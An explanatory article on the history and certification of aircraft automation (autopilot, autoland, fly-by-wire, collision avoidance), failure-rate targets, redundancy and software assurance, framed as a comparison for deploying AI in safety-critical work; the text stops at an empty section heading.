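# How aviation automation became reliable, and whether its pace is a guide to AI

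## What aircraft automation does and how it is approved

Aircraft automation is equipment that takes over part of a pilot's work, such as holding a course, landing in fog or spotting another aircraft on a converging path. Airlines began using it in 1931. On an ordinary airline flight today, the pilots switch the autopilot on soon after take-off and off shortly before landing. In between, they mostly set targets, watch the instruments and talk to air traffic control. The equipment rarely fails. Early versions were much less reliable, and improving them took decades, during which regulators allowed each system to do a little more, airlines flew it, and engineers studied its failures. People now often use this history as a comparison when considering how fast artificial intelligence (AI) can move into work where mistakes can kill people.

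### Four kinds of automation

An autopilot holds an aircraft's heading, height and attitude (the angle of its nose and wings to the horizon), and a modern one can follow a whole route that the crew has typed into a computer. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a forerunner, a gyroscopic stabiliser, at an air safety competition on the Seine on 18 June 1914. According to HistoryNet, its gyroscopes spun at 7,000 revolutions a minute and kept their orientation while the aircraft tilted around them. This relative movement opened valves, compressed air drove pistons, and levers carried the motion to the control surfaces. The device weighed about 40 pounds. Sperry flew past the judges with both arms in the air, then again with the mechanic Emil Cachin standing seven feet out on the wing. The aircraft banked briefly under Cachin's weight and levelled itself. One aviation writer of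 the day declared that the human factor could now disappear from flying. The French then tested the device in the First World War and, according to Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*, found it too heavy and a hindrance in combat manoeuvres.

Airline passengers first flew with an autopilot seventeen years after the Paris demonstration. Eastern Air Transport fitted a Sperry model to a Curtiss Condor in 1931, and TIME reported on a flight for journalists during which the pilot sat with his legs crossed and his hands clasped behind his head. He still had to take off and land himself. TIME argued for the autopilot on the grounds of pilot fatigue, saying that a fresh pilot could make about 50 corrections a minute and a tired one about 20. Eastern had not yet asked the Department of Commerce, which then regulated American aviation, for permission to use the autopilot, and it held the flight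 partly to placate officials after a newspaper learned of the plan. A year and a half later, TIME's *Practiced Robot* judged the installation a success in principle but reported that the autopilot had a bad fault, slamming the controls from side to side, which jerked the aircraft and strained the machinery.

Autoland flies the final approach, the flare (raising the nose just before the wheels touch) and the touchdown without the pilot steering. A US Army team of Captains Carl Crane and George Holloman and the engineer Raymond Stout made the first automatic landing on 23 August 1937 at Dayton, Ohio. Their aircraft, a slow Fokker transport, homed on five radio beacons around the airfield. The Army did not take the idea further. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding* recounts that it became established in Europe, where British European Airways' Trident jets began landing automatically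 with paying passengers in 1965. Permission to land automatically in thick fog came later.

Fly-by-wire replaces the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces with electrical signals. The pilot moves a stick, computers work out how far each surface should move, and hydraulic or electric actuators move it. Designers can also program limits into the computers, so that a pilot who pulls too hard does not stall the aircraft. Concorde, in service from 1976, had an analogue version, and the Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to the airlines in 1988. In a history of cockpit automation for History.com, Becky Little traces the Airbus approach to studies from the 1970s that attributed most accidents to human error. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can disconnect it and fly by hand, but on a fly-by-wire aircraft even flying by hand normally relies on the computers,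 so a total failure of the system is far more dangerous than losing the autopilot.

A collision-avoidance system detects other aircraft independently of air traffic control. The standard one is TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It sends radio queries, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the delay and the altitude to estimate how soon the two aircraft will come closest. If the gap looks too small, it first alerts the crew and then issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. US airlines fitted TCAS across their fleets in the early 1990s, under a legal deadline of the end of 1993. Following its instructions carries a small risk. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of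 Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists two accidents in 2025 in which a crew's response to TCAS in cruise coincided with a serious injury on board.

### The authorities and the path to approval

National or regional authorities approve aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, approves designs, licenses airlines and pilots, and runs air traffic control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approved designs for the EU and a few neighbouring countries since 2003, but national authorities there still license most airlines. Boeing therefore seeks approval first from the FAA and Airbus from EASA, and each agency reviews the other's approval before accepting the aircraft.

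The 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, use it to agree common standards, and it audits how well each state oversees its own aviation. It does not approve aircraft itself. A national authority may not manage to check everything the standards require. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the average audit score reached 69% in 2025, with the main weaknesses in inspection, qualified staff and getting known problems fixed.

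A manufacturer with a new airliner that can land automatically needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. The manufacturer and the regulator agree early on which rules apply and what evidence will show that the aircraft meets them. The manufacturer then spends years producing that evidence through analysis, laboratory rigs and test flights. The rules for on-board systems are broad. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls them "performance-based", meaning that a system has to do what its designers intend and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Whether a hazard is unacceptable depends on the failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft. Engineers grade failure conditions from minor to catastrophic and set numerical limits on how often the serious ones may occur. They also give software and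 electronics a design assurance level, from A to E, which sets how rigorously the developers must build and check them.

A manufacturer that wants to put the same system on an older aircraft type can apply to amend the existing certificate. The work then focuses on what has changed. This is quicker and cheaper, but it assumes that the unchanged parts will behave as before.

To land in fog, an airline needs an operational approval as well as the aircraft's type certificate. The approval permits it to use the equipment in stated conditions. The airline must show that its pilots have trained for such landings, that its mechanics can keep the equipment up to standard, and that the runways have suitable radio guidance and lighting. Regulators tend to grant approval in steps, lowering the minimum cloud height and visibility as the airline builds a record. Two airlines with identical aircraft can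 therefore hold quite different permissions.

After an aircraft enters service, monitoring begins, and the regulator can revise its approval for as long as the type flies. Manufacturers must tell the regulator about serious defects, airlines report faults, and investigators examine accidents. If an unsafe condition turns up, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change aircraft already in service. The directive may give airlines months or a set number of flight hours to comply, or it may ground every aircraft of the type until they have done the work. Other countries' authorities usually adopt the directive of the authority that first certified the design.

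In its roadmap, the FAA credits aviation's safety record to the assignment of responsibilities, disciplined systems engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. The agency is not a neutral judge of its own procedures. Managing risks in service can start only after the regulator has given its approval.

### How safe flying has become

Three organisations publish annual accident figures, and their counts for 2025 differ. ICAO, which counts scheduled flights by aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms, recorded 4 fatal accidents (0.11 per million departures), down from 10 in 2024. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also includes charter flights and recorded 8 fatal accidents, up from 7, in 38.7 million flights, or about 0.21 per million. Boeing covers only larger Western-built jets and lists 3.

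Boeing's list also omits the year's worst crash, Air India 171, which killed 241 people on board. An ICAO study group still classified the accident as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing published, and Boeing's rules exclude that category. So fatal accidents either fell by 60% in 2025 or rose slightly, depending on the definition used. Deaths rose on both wider counts, from 296 to 387 in ICAO's and from 244 to 394 in IATA's, mainly because of the Air India crash.

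Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's figures are mostly noise. Figures for longer periods agree much better. IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60% between the last two decades, with 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Including Air India 171 would raise that count to 32 and change little.

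The longest record of the risk to passengers comes from Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT. He counts deaths per passenger boarding, from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, because he reasons that travellers want to know their odds of dying when they board a flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the series up to the latest update, which Barnett wrote with Jan Reig Torra.

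| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

That is a 39-fold improvement, or roughly a halving of the risk every decade. The last row covers only five years, so it deserves a bit less weight than the others. Barnett prefers whole decades because annual deaths vary widely, from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, on an earlier paper in the series. ICAO's 2025 figure of 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one per 12.8 million, is close to Barnett's last value, even though ICAO's total includes people on the ground.

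### How much of this is due to automation

Automation certainly accounts for some of the improvement in safety, but these totals don't show how much. Barnett said the earlier paper gave no causal account of the trend. In the later one, Barnett suggests a mixture of extensive training, technology such as collision avoidance, and the work of bodies like the FAA and the US accident investigators. Over the same period, jet engines also replaced piston engines and then became far more reliable. Radar let controllers see traffic and pilots see storms, and weather forecasts improved.

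Timing is one reason to be cautious about crediting automation for safer flying. Boeing's summary describes dramatic improvements in the fatal accident rate during the first decade of the jet age, which began in the late 1950s. Fly-by-wire and TCAS were not yet in airline service, and autoland had only just arrived on a few aircraft. Jet types that have since left airline service, such as the Comet, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, had 3.04 fatal hull losses (accidents that killed someone and wrote off the aircraft) per million departures, compared with 0.52 for all jets since 1959. Newer types carry more automation, but they also have better engines and structures, and they have flown in a better-run system.

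Differences in safety between countries also suggest that equipment isn't the only factor. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 passengers in the worst group died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from much the same few manufacturers, so equipment probably can't explain a gap that size. It may explain part of it, since fleets differ, and IATA notes that turboprops were involved in 71% of the 2025 accidents among African operators. But training, airports and the quality of oversight also vary a great deal. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents worldwide in 2025.

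Cruise, where the autopilot does nearly all the flying, takes up 57% of a ninety-minute flight in Boeing's breakdown and accounts for 10% of fatal accidents. Landing, which pilots mostly do by hand, takes up 1% of the time and accounts for 35%. The autopilot can't be credited with the whole difference, because an aircraft in cruise is miles above the ground with time to sort out a problem, while an aircraft about to land has neither height nor time to spare. Better evidence has to come from how each system performed and failed in service.

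Automation also reduced the size of the cockpit crew. Airliners of the 1950s could carry a crew of five, including a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. According to Little, automation and better technology made those three jobs unnecessary and saved the airlines a lot of money. Two pilots now use machines to do the work of five people, at a much lower risk to passengers.

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. He thinks today's AI industry resembles aviation in its early, much less safe years, and would like AI companies to pool their safety data as airlines do. His proposal leaves open whether aviation needed decades to become this reliable and, if so, whether AI will too.

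## Failure targets and how designers show that they are met

The designers of an airliner have to show that any system failure that could cause a crash will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test can run that long, so they measure how often the parts fail, calculate how those failures could combine, and follow a prescribed process for whatever the calculation can't cover, including all the software.

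### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for manufacturers, explains how British regulators arrived at it. In the 1960s they put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so all the systems together could cause one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

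10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The tenth was a rough estimate and the hundred was an assumption. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. Flying has become safer in the meantime. If flights average two and a half hours, IATA's count for 2025 works out at about one fatal accident from any cause per twelve million hours, which is about the rate the British once allowed for systems alone.

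The target is also less strict than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions would produce six catastrophes on average. In practice, many conditions should be well below the limit, and the FAA stresses that the numbers are not its goals for the accident rate.

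Britain also had a target for automatic landing. The Air Registration Board, which then set the country's airworthiness standards, wanted automatic landing to be ten times safer than landing by hand, which had led to about one fatal accident per million landings. It therefore allowed about one fatal accident per ten million automatic landings. By 1960, engineers were working out what this meant for the equipment. In 1968, the requirements still existed only as technical notes and working drafts, because the board was reluctant to fix arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

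Both British targets thus started from the existing accident record and divided it by ten, but for different reasons. The landing target did so because the board demanded a tenfold improvement, and the Concorde target did so because a tenth of accidents were attributed to systems.

The landing target is set per landing, and the Concorde target is set per hour of flight. Under an hourly target, a fault that is dangerous only during the last minute of a ten-hour flight would look ten times safer if designers could average its risk over the whole flight. The FAA's guidance doesn't allow this, so designers calculate the risk of such a fault per flight and treat the flight as if it lasted one hour.

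### Grading the failures

The American rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It requires failure conditions with worse effects to be rarer. The table gives the FAA's categories and the design assurance level that normally goes with each.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
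| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, a much busier crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The regulation sets these targets in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. The numbers in the table are the FAA's approximate guidance on what the words mean. A calculated rate of three in a billion can still pass, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to justify a finer distinction.

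The FAA will not accept a calculation that a failure is too improbable to matter if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability. Other rules cover a few exceptions, such as an engine throwing out fragments of a broken rotor.

Engineers grade the severity of possible failures early in the design, in a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does and consider what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or operated at the wrong moment. Failures of the same equipment can have very different consequences. An autopilot that switches itself off in cruise gives the pilots a bit more work, while one that pushes the nose down fifty feet above a runway can kill everyone on board.

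The rest of the work, including how deep the analysis goes, depends on this grade being correct. Boeing, for example, rated a malfunction of MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as less than catastrophic.

Grading also involves judging how the pilots will respond. The FAA does not think it feasible to put a probability on crew mistakes. If the pilots can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume that they will respond correctly. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the system or the task. So a calculated probability of one in a billion can depend on the pilots responding correctly, without including the chance that they won't.

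### Fault trees

Two documents from SAE International, an engineering society, describe the detailed work, and SAE revised both in December 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, from the first requirements down to individual pieces of equipment and back up through testing. ARP4761A covers the safety analyses. The FAA accepts the methods in these documents when manufacturers apply them correctly, but manufacturers may use other methods.

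A fault tree begins with one failure condition at the top, such as the loss of all pitch control, and works down through the events that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of events if any one of them would be enough, and multiply them if the events must happen together. They continue down to components whose failure rates they know from service or tests. They can then list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the condition at the top. If one failure alone would cause a catastrophic condition, the design has to change.

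Engineers also work upwards from the parts, tracing what would happen if each component failed. This is no longer practical for every element of a modern microchip, so they analyse the chip's functions instead. They make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every way the chip can fail leads to the dangerous result.

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so ARP4761A includes analyses to find hidden connections between them. Engineers check the aircraft zone by zone for places where a fault in one system could damage its neighbour. They study events outside the systems, such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, that could affect several systems at once. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that every channel might share.

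### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A backup can fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft to rely on a single channel. In *When Failure is an Option*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which the FAA criticised in 1995. It had two slides, one doing most of the work and the other in reserve. Because the reserve slide rarely moved, it could fail unnoticed, and the aircraft could then fly for long periods one failure away from disaster.

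The FAA's criteria for assessing systems dated from 1970 and did not prevent it from certifying such a design. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised 25.1309, closed this gap. The new provision applies to any catastrophe that needs only two failures, if one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. It must then meet two limits:

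- With the hidden failure already present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

Multiplied together, these limits give 10⁻⁸, so a designer who only just meets both still misses the one-in-a-billion target by a factor of ten.

The FAA's guidance gives an example of the opposite. One component fails four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so there is up to a 4 in 1,000 chance that it has already failed. Its partner has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a billion, which is within the overall limit, but the design breaks the new rule because 4 in 1,000 is too high. If mechanics checked the first component every 250 hours, the design would just pass.

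The revision also added the "hazardous" category and the ban on catastrophic single failures to the regulation. Where a safety assessment relies on maintenance checks, it made those checks a formal limitation on the aircraft. Most of this was already normal practice. An advisory group had recommended common criteria in May 2010, EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA's version took effect in September 2024. The FAA expected almost no extra cost, since manufacturers already had to satisfy EASA. The fourteen years after the recommendation therefore reflect slow rulemaking more than the time the engineering takes.

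### Two channels, and what they share

Redundancy, or having more than one way to do the same job, lets designers build very reliable systems from moderately reliable parts. Downer traces its modern form to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

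Take a control system with two channels, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails once in 10,000 hours, and both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. If their failures are independent, the probability of losing both is:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

That is 10,000 times better than one channel, though still ten times worse than the limit for a catastrophic failure. A third independent channel would reduce the probability to one in a trillion.

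Now suppose that a small share of each channel's failures, *b*, has a cause that disables both channels at once. If *r* is the failure rate of one channel, the probability of losing both is about:

*b* × *r* + ((1 − *b*) × *r*)²

The first term is the common-cause failures and the second is the coincidences. With *r* at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing both channels in an hour | Compared with independent channels |
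| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 million | – |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9.1 million | 11 times worse |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 | 101 times worse |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,001 times worse |

If common causes account for 1% of each channel's failures, they create nearly all the remaining risk. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would only reduce the chance of all channels failing together from 1 in 990,000 to 1 in a million. For three channels to reach one in a billion, common causes would have to account for no more than about 1 in 100,000 of each channel's failures.

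Such causes do occur. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them at a lower altitude and landed in Jakarta. If each engine failed independently once in 10,000 hours, all four would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion years. The industry thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, although they had separate pumps, power sources and reservoirs.

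Software can fail in this way without any physical damage. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup ran the same program. Both produced a number too large for them to handle and shut down within milliseconds of each other. The rocket then veered off course and broke up 39 seconds into its flight.

Designers reduce the share of failures that the channels have in common by running wires along different routes, using separate power supplies and sometimes giving the channels different processors and programs. Measuring how small that share has become is much harder. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that testing the channels together brings back the problem that redundancy was supposed to solve, because the test has to run long enough to catch the rare occasions when they fail together.

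Extra channels also need a mechanism to compare them and switch between them. If that mechanism had a backup, something would have to manage the backup too. A 1993 report to the FAA, which Downer quotes, concluded that some of these core mechanisms are single points of failure and "just have to work correctly". Designers try to keep them simple.

### Why software gets a process

Engineers can measure how often electronic components fail from wear, heat or manufacturing flaws. A program doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is present in every copy and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs occurs. The program's failure rate would be how often that combination occurs in ordinary flying. To estimate that rate, designers would have to know which combination causes the trouble, and if they knew that, they would correct the program.

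Designers can fully check a simple device by testing every possible state. For a complex device, the FAA accepts that this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states or because there are too many to test. It instead recognises "development assurance", a planned set of activities for finding and correcting mistakes.

For software, the activities come from DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. Developers must write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, and test the code against the requirements. They must also account for any code that they can't trace to a requirement. At Level A, someone other than the developer has to check the work for 30 of the objectives, compared with 18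 at Level B.

The standard has especially strict requirements for how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys the spoilers only when the aircraft's weight is on the wheels and the wheels are turning, the tests need one case with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. A program that ignored one of the two sensors would then fail a test.

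A system's architecture can reduce how rigorously its functions must be developed. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, ARP4754B lets the manufacturer develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to a level as low as C. But a mistake in the requirements that both functions share could make both fail, so the developers have to justify their claim of independence here too.

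DO-178C doesn't attach a failure rate to any level, and engineers aren't allowed to enter one in a fault tree based on the level alone. The fault tree for a flight-control computer therefore includes failure rates for its processor and power supply but none for its software. Meeting Level A is good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The FAA observes that conventional assurance also assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a system, an assumption that doesn't carry over easily to systems that learned their task from data.

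### Why testing cannot show such rates

Running a system for a long time without a failure gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. The rule of three therefore says that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that it is below *p* takes 3/*p* trials without a failure.

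For one channel of the example control system, which has a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, that means 30,000 hours of testing. Four test rigs could run those hours in about ten months. Showing that the British landing target is met would take 30 million automatic landings without a fatal accident caused by the system, which is about nine months of all the world's airline flights at the 2025 level. Showing that the catastrophic limit is met would take three billion hours, which the world's airliners together fly in about thirty years.

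Downer cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Rushby that one test system would need more than 114,000 years to demonstrate a billion hours between failures. That figure is a billion hours converted into years, and a run of that length without a failure would give only 63% confidence that the system meets this target. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand systems running day and night. A single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

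Two papers published in 1993 examined whether software could be shown to meet such targets without such long tests. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it could not. Models that extrapolate from the bugs found so far still need an impossible amount of testing to confirm failure rates this low. Having separate teams write several versions of a program does not avoid the problem either. The versions' failure rates could be multiplied if they failed independently, but experiments had found that they sometimes fail on the same inputs. Showing that they do so rarely enough would again take an impossibly long test.

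In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that an observer with no strong prior opinion, after watching a system run without failure for some period, such as a year, should give it only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. Evidence from a good development process, earlier products or mathematical proof can add to this confidence, but they did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

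Software this reliable could exist, and neither paper showed otherwise. A program might contain no dangerous mistakes, but its developers still couldn't demonstrate that by testing. The papers' argument is strongest against claims based on tests of a new system, and it weakens as a design accumulates millions of hours in service. Downer says airliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted, and he attributes this to what manufacturers had learned from earlier, very similar aircraft in service.

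## Automatic landing, from experiments to operations in fog

Fog was the main reason engineers built automatic landing systems. An autopilot could fly through cloud for hours, but a pilot coming down in fog might not see the runway until it was too late to line up with it. By the late 1950s, British engineers had equipment that landed test aircraft more accurately than pilots did in clear weather. It took until well into the 1970s to meet the British target of one fatal accident in ten million landings and to show regulators that the equipment met it.

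### From smoke shells to 10,000 landings

Researchers at Farnborough in England were trying to land aircraft in fog in the 1920s. According to The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*, they helped pilots find their position by mooring a balloon above the fog or firing smoke shells at set intervals. F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable: but it involves an element of risk".

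By the end of the Second World War, a skilful pilot following the American SCS 51 radio beam could descend to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of the touchdown point, but then had to see the ground to land. These figures come from *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945), an account of Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), which the government set up in 1945 to get aircraft the rest of the way down. BLEU's engineers reasoned that a pilot landing on instruments was only linking the instruments to the controls, and that a machine could do the same. They also considered showing the pilot a picture of the runway, but radio waves short enough to produce a detailed image might not get through the weather.

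Their first problem was that manufacturers had designed autopilots for steady flight at cruising speed. An aircraft flies more slowly on approach, so its control surfaces have less effect and the autopilot has to move them further to correct the same error. BLEU's first autopilot applied at most about one degree of aileron for each degree of roll, which was too little. A replacement from the British firm Smiths allowed stronger corrections, but its level reference became inaccurate after turns, so the engineers added a signal from a pendulum that sensed sideslip.

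Over a hundred recorded approaches, this version was on average 21 yards off the runway's centre line. At touchdown, errors of that size would put roughly one aircraft in five off the edge of a 60-metre-wide runway. Taylor attributed about half of the scatter to the radio beam, so a better autopilot alone could not have solved the problem.

In *Blind Faith*, Ferrier (2024) dates the first complete system to 1950, on a small de Havilland Devon. One research aircraft, an Avro Anson, landed so hard that its undercarriage collapsed. In *The development of Automatic Landing*, a BLEU scientist recalls a period in 1958 when aircraft landed nose wheel first. By October of that year, the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. In December 1962, the aviation minister Julian Amery told Parliament that the total had passed 10,000 safe landings and that Royal Air Force bombers and transports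 were starting to use the system (Hansard, 1962).

Proving that the system met the civil target would have taken about 3,000 times as many landings, all without a fatal accident. BLEU's superintendent, Charnley, reported in *Blind Landing* (1959) that the system performed much better than pilots landing by hand in good visibility, but named safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for airlines. The system had a single channel, so one fault at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

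### Guidance down to the runway

The instrument landing system (ILS), which airlines still use, guides an aircraft with two radio transmitters on the ground. The localizer, beyond the far end of the runway, sends out two tones, one stronger to the left of the centre line and the other stronger to the right. A receiver on board compares them to show which side of the line the aircraft is on. The glideslope transmitter, near the touchdown point, does the same for height, usually marking a path that slopes down at about three degrees.

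Both beams show the aircraft's deviation as an angle, so the same reading means a smaller distance off the path as the aircraft gets closer. An autopilot that kept reacting to the readings as strongly as it had ten miles out would start to swing from side to side. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) describes how Douglas dealt with this on the DC-9. The autopilot gradually reduced its response to the beams as the aircraft descended. After passing a marker beacon shortly before the runway, it relied mainly on a stored rate of descent, because the glideslope signal became too distorted to follow near the ground.

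BLEU wanted better guidance for the last part of the flight. Its engineers laid cables on the ground on either side of the approach path and ran an alternating current through them. Equipment on board sensed the magnetic field of these "leader cables" and calculated how far the aircraft was from the centre line. Unlike a radio beam, the field did not bounce off hangars. But airports would have had to lay and maintain the cables at every runway, and Taylor had already foreseen serious costs in extending them along the approach. Engineers instead improved the localizer's aerials until its beam was accurate enough to follow onto the runway. A localizer approved for Category III landings now also guides the aircraft as it slows on the ground.

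BLEU measured height with a radio altimeter, which sends a signal straight down and measures the echo. An ordinary altimeter works from air pressure, so it lags slightly and is wrong if the crew sets the wrong pressure. A radio altimeter avoids both problems, but it measures the height above whatever is directly underneath. If there is a valley just before the runway, the aircraft appears to climb and then suddenly drop. Taylor listed ground contours as a major difficulty, and the FAA's 1999 guidance on Category III operations, *AC 120-28D*, still had an appendix on irregular terrain.

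On a Boeing 777, the autopilot follows both beams down to about 50 feet. It then raises the nose while the automatic throttle reduces thrust to idle between 50 and 25 feet. At touchdown, the autopilot switches to its rollout mode and steers along the localizer with the rudder and nose wheel.

### The flare

An aircraft on approach descends at 10 to 15 feet per second, and BLEU wanted it to touch down at about 2. Its solution was to make the rate of descent depend on the height:

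*H* + *k* × d*H*/d*t* = 0

Here *H* is the height in feet, d*H*/d*t* is how fast the height is changing, and *k* is a time in seconds. Rearranging the equation gives a sink rate of *H* ÷ *k*, so halving the height halves the sink rate. BLEU analysed manual landings and found that pilots follow the same kind of curve, with *k* at about 1.5 seconds. For automatic landings, a *k* of about 4.5 seconds worked best. If the aircraft is sinking at 12.5 feet per second, the pilot's curve begins at 19 feet and the automatic one at 56, which makes the automatic flare gentler.

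An aircraft that followed this law exactly would never touch down, because its sink rate would shrink toward zero as it neared the runway. A designer can avoid this by aiming the curve below the runway. If *k* is 4.5 seconds and the curve aims nine feet below the runway, the sink rate is (*H* + 9) ÷ 4.5, which is 2 feet per second at touchdown.

| Height | Sink rate, basic law | Sink rate, aimed 9 feet below | Time since 50 feet, aimed 9 feet below |
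| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 feet | 11.1 ft/s | 13.1 ft/s | 0 s |
| 25 feet | 5.6 ft/s | 7.6 ft/s | 2.5 s |
| 10 feet | 2.2 ft/s | 4.2 ft/s | 5.1 s |
| 5 feet | 1.1 ft/s | 3.1 ft/s | 6.5 s |
| Touchdown | 0 (never reached) | 2.0 ft/s | 8.5 s |

A very soft landing uses a lot of runway. At 132 knots an aircraft covers about 220 feet per second, and under the basic law it would take three seconds to sink from ten feet to five, travelling nearly 700 feet. British engineers met this problem on the Vickers VC10 airliner. Lumsden recounts in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that the third aircraft they tested landed softly but too far down the runway, so they had to reprogram the flare computer to allow for small aerodynamic differences between aircraft of the same type.

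### Approach categories

Ferrier says BLEU and its partners expected approval all the way to touchdown to take longer than airlines would wait. They proposed approving the system in steps, and ICAO adopted the idea as a set of approach categories. Each has a decision height, at which the pilots must abandon the approach if they can't see enough to continue, and a minimum runway visual range, which is how far a pilot can see along the runway. The German limits that applied at Munich in 2011 were:

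| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIa | 50 to 100 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | 75 metres |
| IIIc | None | None |

The figures have varied between countries and over time. In 1963, Category II went down only to 400 metres. But the main difference for pilots between Category II and Category IIIb has stayed much the same. In Category II they see the runway from at least 100 feet, so they have around ten seconds to judge whether the aircraft is in the right place. In Category IIIb the wheels may touch before the pilots have seen anything useful, and the equipment has to finish the landing even if part of it fails.

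### Designing for a failure near the ground

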